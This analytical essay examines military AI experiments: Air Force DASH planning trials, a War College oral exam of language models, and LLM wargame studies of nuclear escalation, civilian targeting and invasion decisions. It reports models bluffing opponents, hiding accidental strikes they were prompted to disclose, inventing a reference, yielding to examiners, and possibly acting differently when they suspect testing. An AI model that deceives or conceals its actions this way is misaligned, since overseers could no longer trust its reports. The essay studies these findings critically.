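| DASH 3, September | Drafting complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable (best tool) |

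In DASH 1, crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), credits the software with the improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the unaided round came first.

DASH 2 produced the most striking number. Matching weapons to targets is slow work, because one attack may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link. The timings in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the series. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used them to calculate that the software was about 400 times faster:

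- People: 960 seconds ÷ 3 plans = 320 seconds per plan.
- Software: 8 seconds ÷ 10 plans = 0.8 seconds per plan.
- 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400.

This is correct as a rate of output. But a commander waiting for a set of options cares about when the set arrives, and by that measure the software was 120 times faster (960 ÷ 8). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came sixteen times faster. The Air Force has not published the timings that would explain why these figures differ. The human baseline evidently varied, since one airman told DefenseScoop that the task took his crew about 10 minutes without the software.

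In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British crews had to plan for several forces at once. Some problems were routine, such as diverting aircraft from a damaged base, but others were odd, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported the official results in January 2026. It describes the software as "up to 90% faster", which doesn't quite match its other figures, a drop from 19 minutes to less than one, because a 90 percent cut would leave nearly two minutes.

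### Errors, and the meaning of "viable"

Officials seemed to disagree about how good the DASH 2 plans were. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". A few days later, General Claude told reporters that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a plan might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

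Both statements can be true if people made many mistakes too, as they did on the harder task in DASH 3. The tools may also have differed widely, which an average would not show. According to Henley, one correction to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate for DASH 2, so "on par" could mean that people and tools both did well or that both did badly.

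Even if people and software make equally many errors, the software's may be harder to catch. A crew knows roughly where its own three plans are weak, but it has to search each of the software's ten for errors such as a missing weather forecast. If checking took a minute per plan, the software would lose most of its 120-fold speed advantage, because its ten plans would be ready in a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the crew's three.

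Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. A crew cannot check plans at that rate, so it has to rely on the software's ranking. The filtering argument about targets therefore applies to plans as well.

The Air Force has not published its scoring rules for DASH 3 either. Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the grouping of forces, so a "viable and tactically valid" plan was probably one that the available forces could carry out within those limits. There is no published account of anyone testing the plans against an enemy who could react. The score also did not cover whether the operation was worth mounting, because both the people and the software received the commander's intent in a briefing.

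Weather, the subject of General Claude's example, played only a small part in DASH 3. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields. The 97 percent score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to account for cloud.

Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material and often forgot or misremembered it, while the best software did not. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also converted every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing into a form its software could use. Somebody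 would have to repeat that work for a new crisis, and the time of under a minute evidently excludes it.

The published comparison also favours the software because it sets the best tool against people in general. Suppose all seven teams had built equally good tools, each with an 80 percent chance of producing a viable plan, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each. The luckiest tool would be expected to score about 90 percent. The Air Force has not disclosed how many plans it scored, how the other tools did, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from people.

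Luck is still unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points. DASH 3 is fairly good evidence that software can fit many constraints together better than hurried staff working outside their usual training, provided the software has clean data and somebody else has set the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table predicts this, since it puts tasks with plentiful data and clear judgement among those that machines do better.

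### Four hours out of twenty-four

A 400-fold gain in planning speed, even if real, would speed up the whole decision loop much less. A hypothetical headquarters works on a 24-hour cycle, with 4 hours for writing the plan and 20 for everything else, such as collecting reports, getting approval, briefing units, moving fuel and assessing damage. Software that plans 400 times faster cuts the 4 hours to 36 seconds, but the other 20 hours remain, so the full cycle runs about 1.2 times as fast as before.

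Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Here *f* is one-sixth and *s* is 400. Making *s* a million would not noticeably change the answer. To double its overall speed, the headquarters would have to save another 8 hours in the other stages.

An Air Force experiment in May 2026 gives a rough idea of the gain in speed when software helps with several stages and people remain involved. It linked three tools, which identified what incoming reports described, matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and drafted courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports one participating captain's estimate that his team, which had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, could now complete five or six in that time.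 The Air Force was still analysing its data, but a gain of five or six times is far smaller than one of 400 times.

The arithmetic leaves out one benefit. A headquarters that can plan in seconds can wait until the last moment and use reports that arrive up to four hours later than the old schedule allowed. It can also write a new plan if the enemy moves, although its units will still need time to change what they are doing.

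### The War College examination

In the DASH experiments, software worked out how to carry out a commander's intent. The Army War College teaches senior officers to think about what that intent should be, and tests them with an oral examination at the end of their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton gave this examination to four language models in February and March 2026, and reported on it in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (2026).

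A student answers three questions from a list of 12, speaking for about five minutes on each before ten minutes of follow-up questions. The models answered two or three questions from the same list, by voice and without course materials. One question required a US strategy to stop hostile powers from gaining a presence in the Western Hemisphere, and another required the candidate to choose one of the military's regional commands and explain how to confront the most serious threat from that region. The examiners demanded theories and historical examples, and challenged incomplete answers.

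The examiners gave equal weight to three things: strategic thinking, communication, and how well the candidate integrated ideas from different courses. In strategic thinking, an outstanding candidate reasons creatively, ethically or historically and anticipates other viewpoints, while a failing one makes logical errors or has no strategic perspective. A student needs at least a B in each category.

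| Model | Mean grade (out of 4.33) | Lowest and highest | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.98 (A) | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 3.38 (B+) | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 3.38 (B+) | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 (Google) | 3.28 (B+) | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

All four passed on their combined grades, but ChatGPT's lowest score was a B minus, and a student fails if the panel lets that grade stand in any category. Boyce and colleagues calculate that Claude's lead had less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck. This probably overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 57 scores as independent when only eight examiners gave them. An examiner who likes a performance tends to mark it up in all three categories. Claude led in all three panels, which is better evidence than the calculation.

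The examiners knew they were grading machines, and their opinions varied a good deal. One gave grades that averaged in the A range but predicted below-average or failing grades in a later survey. Boyce and colleagues suggest using anonymous transcripts in future, which would also let examiners grade models and students without knowing which was which.

The follow-up questions exposed the models' weaknesses. ChatGPT presented an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. All four models tended to back down when an examiner objected. Grok, for example, immediately agreed that its answer was too tactical, and Claude conceded a planning error just as quickly.

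These examples do not prove that the models lack conviction, because a model should concede a real error. To test conviction, the examiners would also have to challenge correct answers and count how often each model abandoned them. A model that often did so would end up agreeing with a general who had firm opinions, so it could hardly displace his judgement or be relied on to tell him when he was wrong.

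Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the examination tests a candidate's grasp of strategic frameworks and not independent decisions with serious consequences. A candidate who recommends a blockade never has to watch the enemy respond or decide when to lift it. Some human students will also pass and turn out to be poor strategists, and Washington had many people who could have passed before it went to war with Iran.

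### A planning assistant in three exercises

The War College has also watched staff plan with a language model. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long classified wargame in late May 2025 with Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. When staff asked how long a movement would take, Donovan produced a guess because it could not calculate the answer. It could not reason about terrain or distance, and it did not retain earlier rounds unless somebody managed its memory. The contract paid for licences but not for further development, so these problems remained.

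A movement table that is wrong by six hours can leave a brigade without fuel. But engineers can fix such faults, and later that year the DASH 3 tools handled fuel and routes in under a minute. Donovan's failure is a good reason for staffs not to rely on a general-purpose chatbot for calculations, but it is weak evidence that software cannot plan.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports two exercises from July 2025. In one, a team planning for the Pacific asked the AI system Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound, but after half an hour the players discovered that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game.

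The West Point cadets resisted most bad advice about aircraft, but they could see the aircraft for themselves. A shortage is much harder to notice when the plan omits it. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how a team without Donovan would have done, and people also become attached to their own bad first plans.

In the other exercise, students training as Army strategists drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan raised Taiwan, an omission that a human facilitator noticed. Donovan's first recommendation was also far more aggressive than the policy the students settled on. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason abductively, much as Hunter and Bowen argued about machine learning in general. One omission by one model, GPT-4o, is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their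 evidence anecdotal. The episode is more useful as a warning about using such software for a second opinion, because the students could have found that it agreed with them about what mattered and become more confident in an incomplete policy.

### Tidy plans that hide a choice

A plan can be free of errors and still leave the main decision unmade. Denzel (2026) argues this in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, drawing on experience as a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where the staff used Claude through Maven, along with other models. The argument has four steps.

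1. The objectives of a campaign compete for the same forces, so somebody has to decide which comes first and which risks to accept.
2. No amount of data contains that decision. A person with authority has to make it.
3. Language models readily produce balanced plans that give every objective a share and look complete.
4. Staffs may take a complete plan for a decided one, and nobody makes the choice.

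Suppose a headquarters has eight air-defence batteries, and an air base and a port each need six. A balanced plan sends four to each. The batteries can arrive in time and have enough fuel, so the plan might well count as viable in a test like DASH 3. But it protects neither place. Somebody has to choose between the base and the port, and perhaps explain the choice to an ally that depends on the one left exposed.

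Denzel acknowledges that staffs wrote balanced compromises long before they had language models, but he argues that drafting used to be slow enough to make planners dwell on the difficult parts. A commander can instead ask the model to rank the objectives and give reasons, which it will do. That makes the choice visible, but if the commander accepts the ranking without weighing it, the model's output has settled a question of strategy more directly than the balanced plan did.

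Denzel's own staff found a better use for the drafts. U.S. Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, look after an alliance and carry out policy, duties that have different authorities and measures of success. Each framework the models produced was neat but favoured one role at the expense of another. Since new drafts took almost no effort, the planners made several and looked for where each failed. They then advised the commander to stop trying to fit everything into one framework and to keep three roles, each with its own missions. This is one planner's account of his own headquarters, with no comparison case, but in it the software helped people find a decision that they then made themselves.

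### One model for many commanders

The US Army prefers to tell junior leaders what a commander wants and let them work out how to achieve it, an approach it calls mission command. Theo Lipsky, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that AI could undo this without anyone ordering it. If commanders at every level consult the same model, they will still sign their own orders, but much of the thinking behind those orders will come from the model.

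Lipsky draws on Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in the Crimean War and came to believe that generals mostly imagined their control over battles. In Tolstoy's novels, victory depends on countless small events that only people close to the fighting can see. Lipsky argues that AI systems only appear to show commanders all of those events at once, because models fill gaps in the reports with familiar patterns and present the result with confidence. A young lieutenant may then believe the screen over what he can see.

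Armies already teach thousands of officers to think alike, partly so that they can predict one another's actions. A shared model will also give different advice to units that feed it different reports. Software can spread authority as well as concentrate it. Delta, for example, lets Ukrainian commanders near the front assign weapons without asking a distant headquarters. Lipsky's worry is most serious where local reports are scarce, because the model then bases most of its advice on general patterns. An enemy with access to the same model could also use it to predict what many units will do.

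Buying models from several companies would help somewhat, and the Air Force has built software that lets it swap one supplier's tool for another's. But models from different suppliers may still give the same answer. The War College examiners let candidates choose a regional command, and all four models chose Indo-Pacific Command. Boyce and colleagues attribute this to how much has been published about that region, though many officers would probably have made the same choice.

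Lipsky would limit AI mainly to frequent, routine tasks, such as forecasting when a battalion will need fuel, and would make officers prove regularly that they can plan without it. He also suggests exercises with models that deliberately give false information, an idea he takes from George Marshall, who gave students bad maps when he led the Army's Infantry School between the world wars.

### Where the saved hours go

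One answer to both Denzel's and Lipsky's worries is that faster drafting leaves people more time for judgement. The hypothetical headquarters with the 24-hour cycle could have its draft in 36 seconds, spend an hour checking it and two hours arguing about whether the base or the port matters more, and still finish almost an hour early. Junior commanders could spend some of the time saved looking at the ground themselves. A Canadian captain who took part in DASH 3 hoped that AI would free people to concentrate on "the human aspects of warfare". Denzel concludes that faster planning should lead commanders and staffs to slow down.

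This answer assumes that the hours saved involved little judgement. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. An officer who has spent four hours working out why a port needs six batteries will know what to do when two break down, while one who has only read the answer may not. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want staffs to think about a problem before they consult the software. That would preserve some of the benefit of planning and might have helped the team that accepted Donovan's first plan.

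A headquarters may also use the saved time to produce more work. The captain in the May 2026 experiment measured his gain in extra taskings, and the Air Force has emphasised speed and the number of options in its announcements about DASH. Staffs will probably write more plans if their superiors judge them by how many they write.

The Air Force's more recent work may come closer to testing judgement. After a later sprint, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quoted Ohlund as saying that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. The article gives no results for speed or viability, and a viability score would not be enough for such problems. A better experiment would give two staffs the same software and two incompatible objectives, and make one staff wait an hour before approving a plan. The evaluators would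 then ask each commander which objective they had given up and why.

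## Language models in simulated crises

The War College examiners asked language models to talk about strategy, while other researchers have let models run imaginary countries and recorded what they did. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) produced the first widely cited result in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models play national leaders, who chose from a fixed list of actions each turn, and scored how far each model escalated. The models, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2, tended to escalate. Stanford HAI notes in a policy brief on the study that a model may make fewer emotional decisions than a person and still be less predictable and more escalatory.

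AI companies have since replaced all five models, and researchers have built longer games in which models remember what their opponents did. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. Escalation therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how people instruct it and set it up.

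### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had earlier argued that machines would lack the fears behind human strategy. He used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two fictional countries loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. On each turn a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces an intended action and then chooses its actual one. Both sides move at the same time.

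The models choose from an "escalation ladder" of 30 options, an idea Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gives each option a number, but the models receive only the verbal descriptions. Complete surrender is −95, returning all forces to their starting positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities is 1,000.

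The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. A model that answers a nuclear threat with sanctions therefore usually loses territory, even if the sanctions are sensible. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that launches alone can win, which no government facing a nuclear-armed enemy could count on.

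### How often they used nuclear weapons

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached 450 or above. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne also gives 95 percent for a different measure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure in that milder sense.

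The count of nuclear use is probably a little too high, because two of the options above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities and involve no explosion. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if no weapon went off later in any of those games, at least 17 of the 21 games still included a nuclear strike.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because of accidents that Payne had built into the games. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming a more severe one, and accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

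The 46 accidents, spread over 18 games, were a crude version of Clausewitz's friction, and the models handled them badly. When a model's action was an accident, the program told it privately and prompted it to consider saying so. No model ever did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Opponents de-escalated after only about one in six nuclear strikes.

### Bluffs and concessions

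Payne reports that the models used deception without being instructed to. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced on 75 percent of turns, Claude on 72 percent and Gemini on 50 percent. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more serious moves, as if it had been building trust in order to exploit it.

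Part of that pattern comes from Payne's rule that an action matched an announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other. Near the bottom of the ladder the options are close together, so a model could announce comprehensive sanctions (30), launch a ground advance (70) and still be counted as matching. Near the top, neighbouring options are mostly 100 or more points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. The direction of Claude's mismatches is better evidence, because its actions went further than its announcements far more often than they fell short.

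According to the paper's appendix, a model also received its opponent's announcement only after both had moved. A false announcement could not mislead the opponent about the current turn, though it could affect the opponent's later expectations. The models' private notes contain long passages about reputation, so "deception" is a fair word for some of their behavior, but announcements were a weak way to deceive in this game.

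Eight of the 30 options available to the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. In about 650 choices, no model took any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times.

The briefings are a more likely cause of this than the scoring. They told the leaders in various ways that backing down or losing would be a disaster. A symbolic concession, by contrast, scores −5, only five points below a return to the starting positions, so it would have meant losing almost no territory. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His experiment cannot separate these explanations, so somebody would have to rerun it with neutral briefings.

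### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, stated in the briefing, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
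| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six games without one, a count that includes its game against itself. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, to their disadvantage. In one game, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on the same turn that Gemini forecast it would stick to conventional forces.

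There were few games, but luck does not explain the result very well. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling among its eight deadline games would be 28 in 924, or about 3 percent.

A more serious difficulty is that the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. According to one briefing, survival required decisive nuclear action before the enemy struck. Another, about a government facing overthrow, included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence for the deadline's effect comes from the least dramatic of these scenarios, a race for rare-earth minerals in which the side with more territory on turn 15 would get the whole concession. GPT-5.2 played it twice, using nuclear weapons and winning both times.

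A deadline gives a human commander less time to think, but GPT-5.2 could reason as fully on turn 15 as on turn 1, so these results don't show what happens when machines leave people too little time. The deadline mattered because after the last turn GPT-5.2 could neither recover lost ground nor face retaliation. People who play repeated games in laboratories also tend to cooperate less in the last round, for the same reason. A model that is restrained in open-ended games may therefore be less restrained in a crisis with an ultimatum.

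### Hospitals, bridges and the choice of model

Strategic judgement includes deciding which means are acceptable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to find out what limits models observe when they choose targets. In each simulation, one model ran all six countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

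| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37 | 22 | 23 |

The top row makes the models look more prone to striking civilians than they were, because it counts every simulation with at least one civilian strike among up to 252 actions (six countries, 14 turns, three actions each). A program choosing at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets per simulation, or one in every six possible actions. Llama hit one in every 73 and Gemini one in every 280, so the models avoided civilians fairly strongly, though not reliably. Still, a single strike on a hospital is grave. Drinkall puts the expected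 deaths at 210, based on the average of three real attacks.

The expected harm per strike rose as the simulations went on. Each turn began with a summary of what everyone had just done, so the models may have been responding to violence with more violence, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Drinkall concedes that the models may have been encouraged to strike because half the options they were given were strikes.

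The comparison between models is more useful than the totals. Llama chose civilian targets nearly four times as often as Gemini from the same list in the same crisis, a large enough gap to be statistically convincing. GPT-4o's position between them is less certain. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes. A defence ministry that buys one model rather than another may therefore be choosing a limit on the means it uses without discussing it, much as a designer's hidden setting imposes one in a targeting system. The ministry could write its own limit into the instructions, but how well the models would follow it needs further testing, which Drinkall calls for.

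### What makes a model more willing to invade

Long games make it hard to see which consideration drove a choice, so Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested single decisions. A model was told that it led a nuclear-armed power, given a plan for an intervention, and asked to answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion within a month. Seven features of the situation each had two versions, giving 128 combinations. Each combination appeared in five stories, some plainly based on Iraq, Ukraine and Taiwan, for a total of 640 vignettes. GPT-4o mini answered each vignette 100 times.

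The average answer was 35. The table gives the average change in the score when a feature moved from its lower version to its higher one.

| Feature | Lower and higher version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% / 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory | At most 30% / at least 70% | +22.9 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year / closing soon | +1.1 |
| Civilian deaths | At most 5,000 / at least 10,000 | −5.7 |
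| Economic damage | At most 2% / at least 5% of GDP | −6.5 |
| Deaths among the invader's troops | At most 1,000 / at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| International condemnation | Limited / universal | −8.9 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths affected the score least of all the costs. But the two levels of civilian deaths tested differ only by a factor of two, while the two levels of military deaths differ by a factor of ten. A model that gave equal weight to both kinds of death would probably change its score more in response to the military ones. His finding that costs mattered mainly when support and the odds of victory were high calls for similar caution, because when both are low the score is already near the bottom and cannot fall much further.

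The question's wording also didn't fit some of the vignettes. All five ended by asking whether to invade "Country B", but in one, Country B is the friendly island that the leader is supposed to defend from a third country. In another, the plan is for air strikes only, with no ground troops. The models evidently answered the question as intended, and the island vignette got the highest score of the five.

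The other models mostly responded to the same features, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, oddly, gave intervention lower scores when victory was more likely. The models' average scores for intervening differed enormously. GPT-4o averaged 2 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39, a gap larger than the effect of any feature in the table. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model from the same company as GPT-4o, scored close to the top of the range. It therefore makes little sense to say what "AI" would decide about an intervention.

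### People in the same chair

Neither Payne nor Drinkall had human players, so their results can't show whether the models escalated more often than people would have. Payne compares his results with history, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But his game, unlike real crises, awarded points for territory, and many people who would never order a real nuclear strike have launched one in a computer game.

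Payne cites an earlier comparison in which national security experts and language models faced the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and hardly adapted to different kinds of opponent. This direct comparison is better evidence, and it supports the worry about escalation. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5.2's long stretches of restraint suggest that the finding may not hold for every later model.

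Evidence about speed comes from a wargame that people played at RAND, an American research institute, about countries that rely heavily on autonomous forces. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that machine decision-making can lead to unintended escalation, partly because of the machines' speed. The other reasons were that machines do not understand a situation as people do, that many countries are willing to use them, and that nobody has much experience with them.

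The danger in RAND's game is different from the one in Payne's. Machines in RAND's game acted on authority that people had given them and did not choose a country's aims, but they could create a new situation before people had responded to the last one. That fits Johnson's argument about tactical events that escalate and Perrow's about tightly coupled systems. The game is modest evidence because no country had fielded forces of this kind on a large scale, so it reflects what informed people expected of them. Wong and colleagues themselves recommended more wargames at the operational and strategic levels.

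### Where the aggression might come from

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked with Rivera and colleagues, suspects that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, according to The Decoder, referring to the Cold War general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons. Books about war and strategy say more about crises that escalated than about ones that faded away. Payne adds that much Cold War writing treated small nuclear weapons as usable, which might explain why the main threshold for his models was the destruction of cities rather than the first nuclear explosion.

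This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Companies train their models on much the same books, yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini behaved very differently. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to later training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

The models may also recognise that they are being tested and respond differently. Their developers constantly test them for dangerous behaviour, and a story about the leader of "State Alpha" does not look much like a real embassy cable. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such an effect in its title, alignment being the match between a model's conduct and what people want from it. If so, an experiment may show only how a model behaves in experiments. A model might act more cautiously than it would in a real crisis, or more aggressively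 because it treats the scenario as fiction in which bombing has no consequences.

The models lose nothing if a simulated crisis ends in war. Payne thinks that fear, which his models may lack, did much to hold Kennedy and Khrushchev back during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People in a wargame are not in danger either, which is another reason to put them through the same games. If they held back where the models did not, the difference would come from what the people brought to the game rather than from any real danger.

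### Do the models ever reconsider the aim?

In all these experiments a person wrote the aim into the prompt, so the political test is what the model does with that aim. Clausewitz argues in Book I, chapter 2 of *On War* that once the effort outweighs the value of the political object, the government must give up the object and make peace. To apply this rule, a model must judge whether the aim is still worth the effort, as well as pursue it cleverly.

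By that rule, the minerals game produced the worst result in any of these studies. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and used nuclear weapons. That defeat was the loss of a mining concession, but the briefing had called the loss total, and GPT-5.2 accepted that description. In its stated reasoning, it compared the risk of nuclear use only with losing and did not consider whether rare earths were worth a nuclear war, as a cabinet might have.

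Claude did much the same in another game, when it cited "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'" as a reason to press on. That sentence was part of the story, not an order from a superior. But in the scenario about an imminent enemy strike, Claude noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and opened by sending its forces back to their starting positions. It later won that game by escalating.

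From this angle, GPT-5.2's losing games look better than their scores. Without a deadline, it repeatedly wrote that it aimed both to recover territory and to avoid nuclear use, and when the two conflicted it usually gave up the territory. Payne calls this apparently pathological passivity, and by the rules of his game it was. Yet when GPT-5.2 played itself, the crisis lasted 40 turns, the territory hardly moved, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The game counts this as a stalemate, but most governments would accept that outcome.

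That could be judgement, since the model put a limit on means above the aim it had been given, or it could be a habit from training that happened to suit a long crisis and failed in a short one. If it was judgement, the model should risk more when more is at stake, such as its country's survival rather than a mine. Chupilkin's results are not encouraging for that reading. The purpose of the war, which ranged from stopping a massacre to seizing a neighbour's capital, moved the average score by at most 13 points, about half as much as the war's popularity at home did.

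No model in Payne's games gave up an aim openly or offered to settle for less. American leaders, by contrast, changed their demands on Iran several times in the first six weeks of the war. Their inconsistency reflected poorly on them, but it left them able to stop fighting. A model that follows its prompt for 40 turns applies only the judgement that the prompt's author had when writing it.

For now, this matters most when language models give advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to help with choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. If a minister asked such a model for its recommendation, it might never suggest a concession. This would be the filtering problem in its most serious form, because the minister would not see the way out of the war. The same models might well include a concession if the minister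 asked for every option instead of one recommendation, but nobody asked for that in these games.

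## Air defence and nuclear warning: decisions limited by missile flight time

The language models in Payne's simulated crises could take as long as they needed over each move, but people who watch for real missiles have their thinking time limited by the missile's flight time. These deadlines date from the late 1950s, decades before machine learning. In 1959, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its own missiles before the Soviet ones destroyed them. The first American radars for this purpose gave about fifteen minutes' notice.

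Armed forces responded to short flight times by buying faster sensors and deciding in advance how to respond when they indicated an attack. Ships and air-defence batteries have used this approach in combat. Two of their worst mistakes show how people and machines each fail when they have only minutes to act.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Standing rules let a captain defend his ship without asking Washington, and Captain Will Rogers believed an F-14 fighter was about to attack it.

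The ship's Aegis air-defence system had the correct data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at a fighter's speed.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains how the crew came to think the airliner was a fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar's query with a code, and some codes are only for military use. An operator picked up a military code from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner, which was taking off. Aegis then detected the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds, so the officer in charge of air defence kept to the first identification. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule to make sure. The sailor missed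 the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the plane was late.

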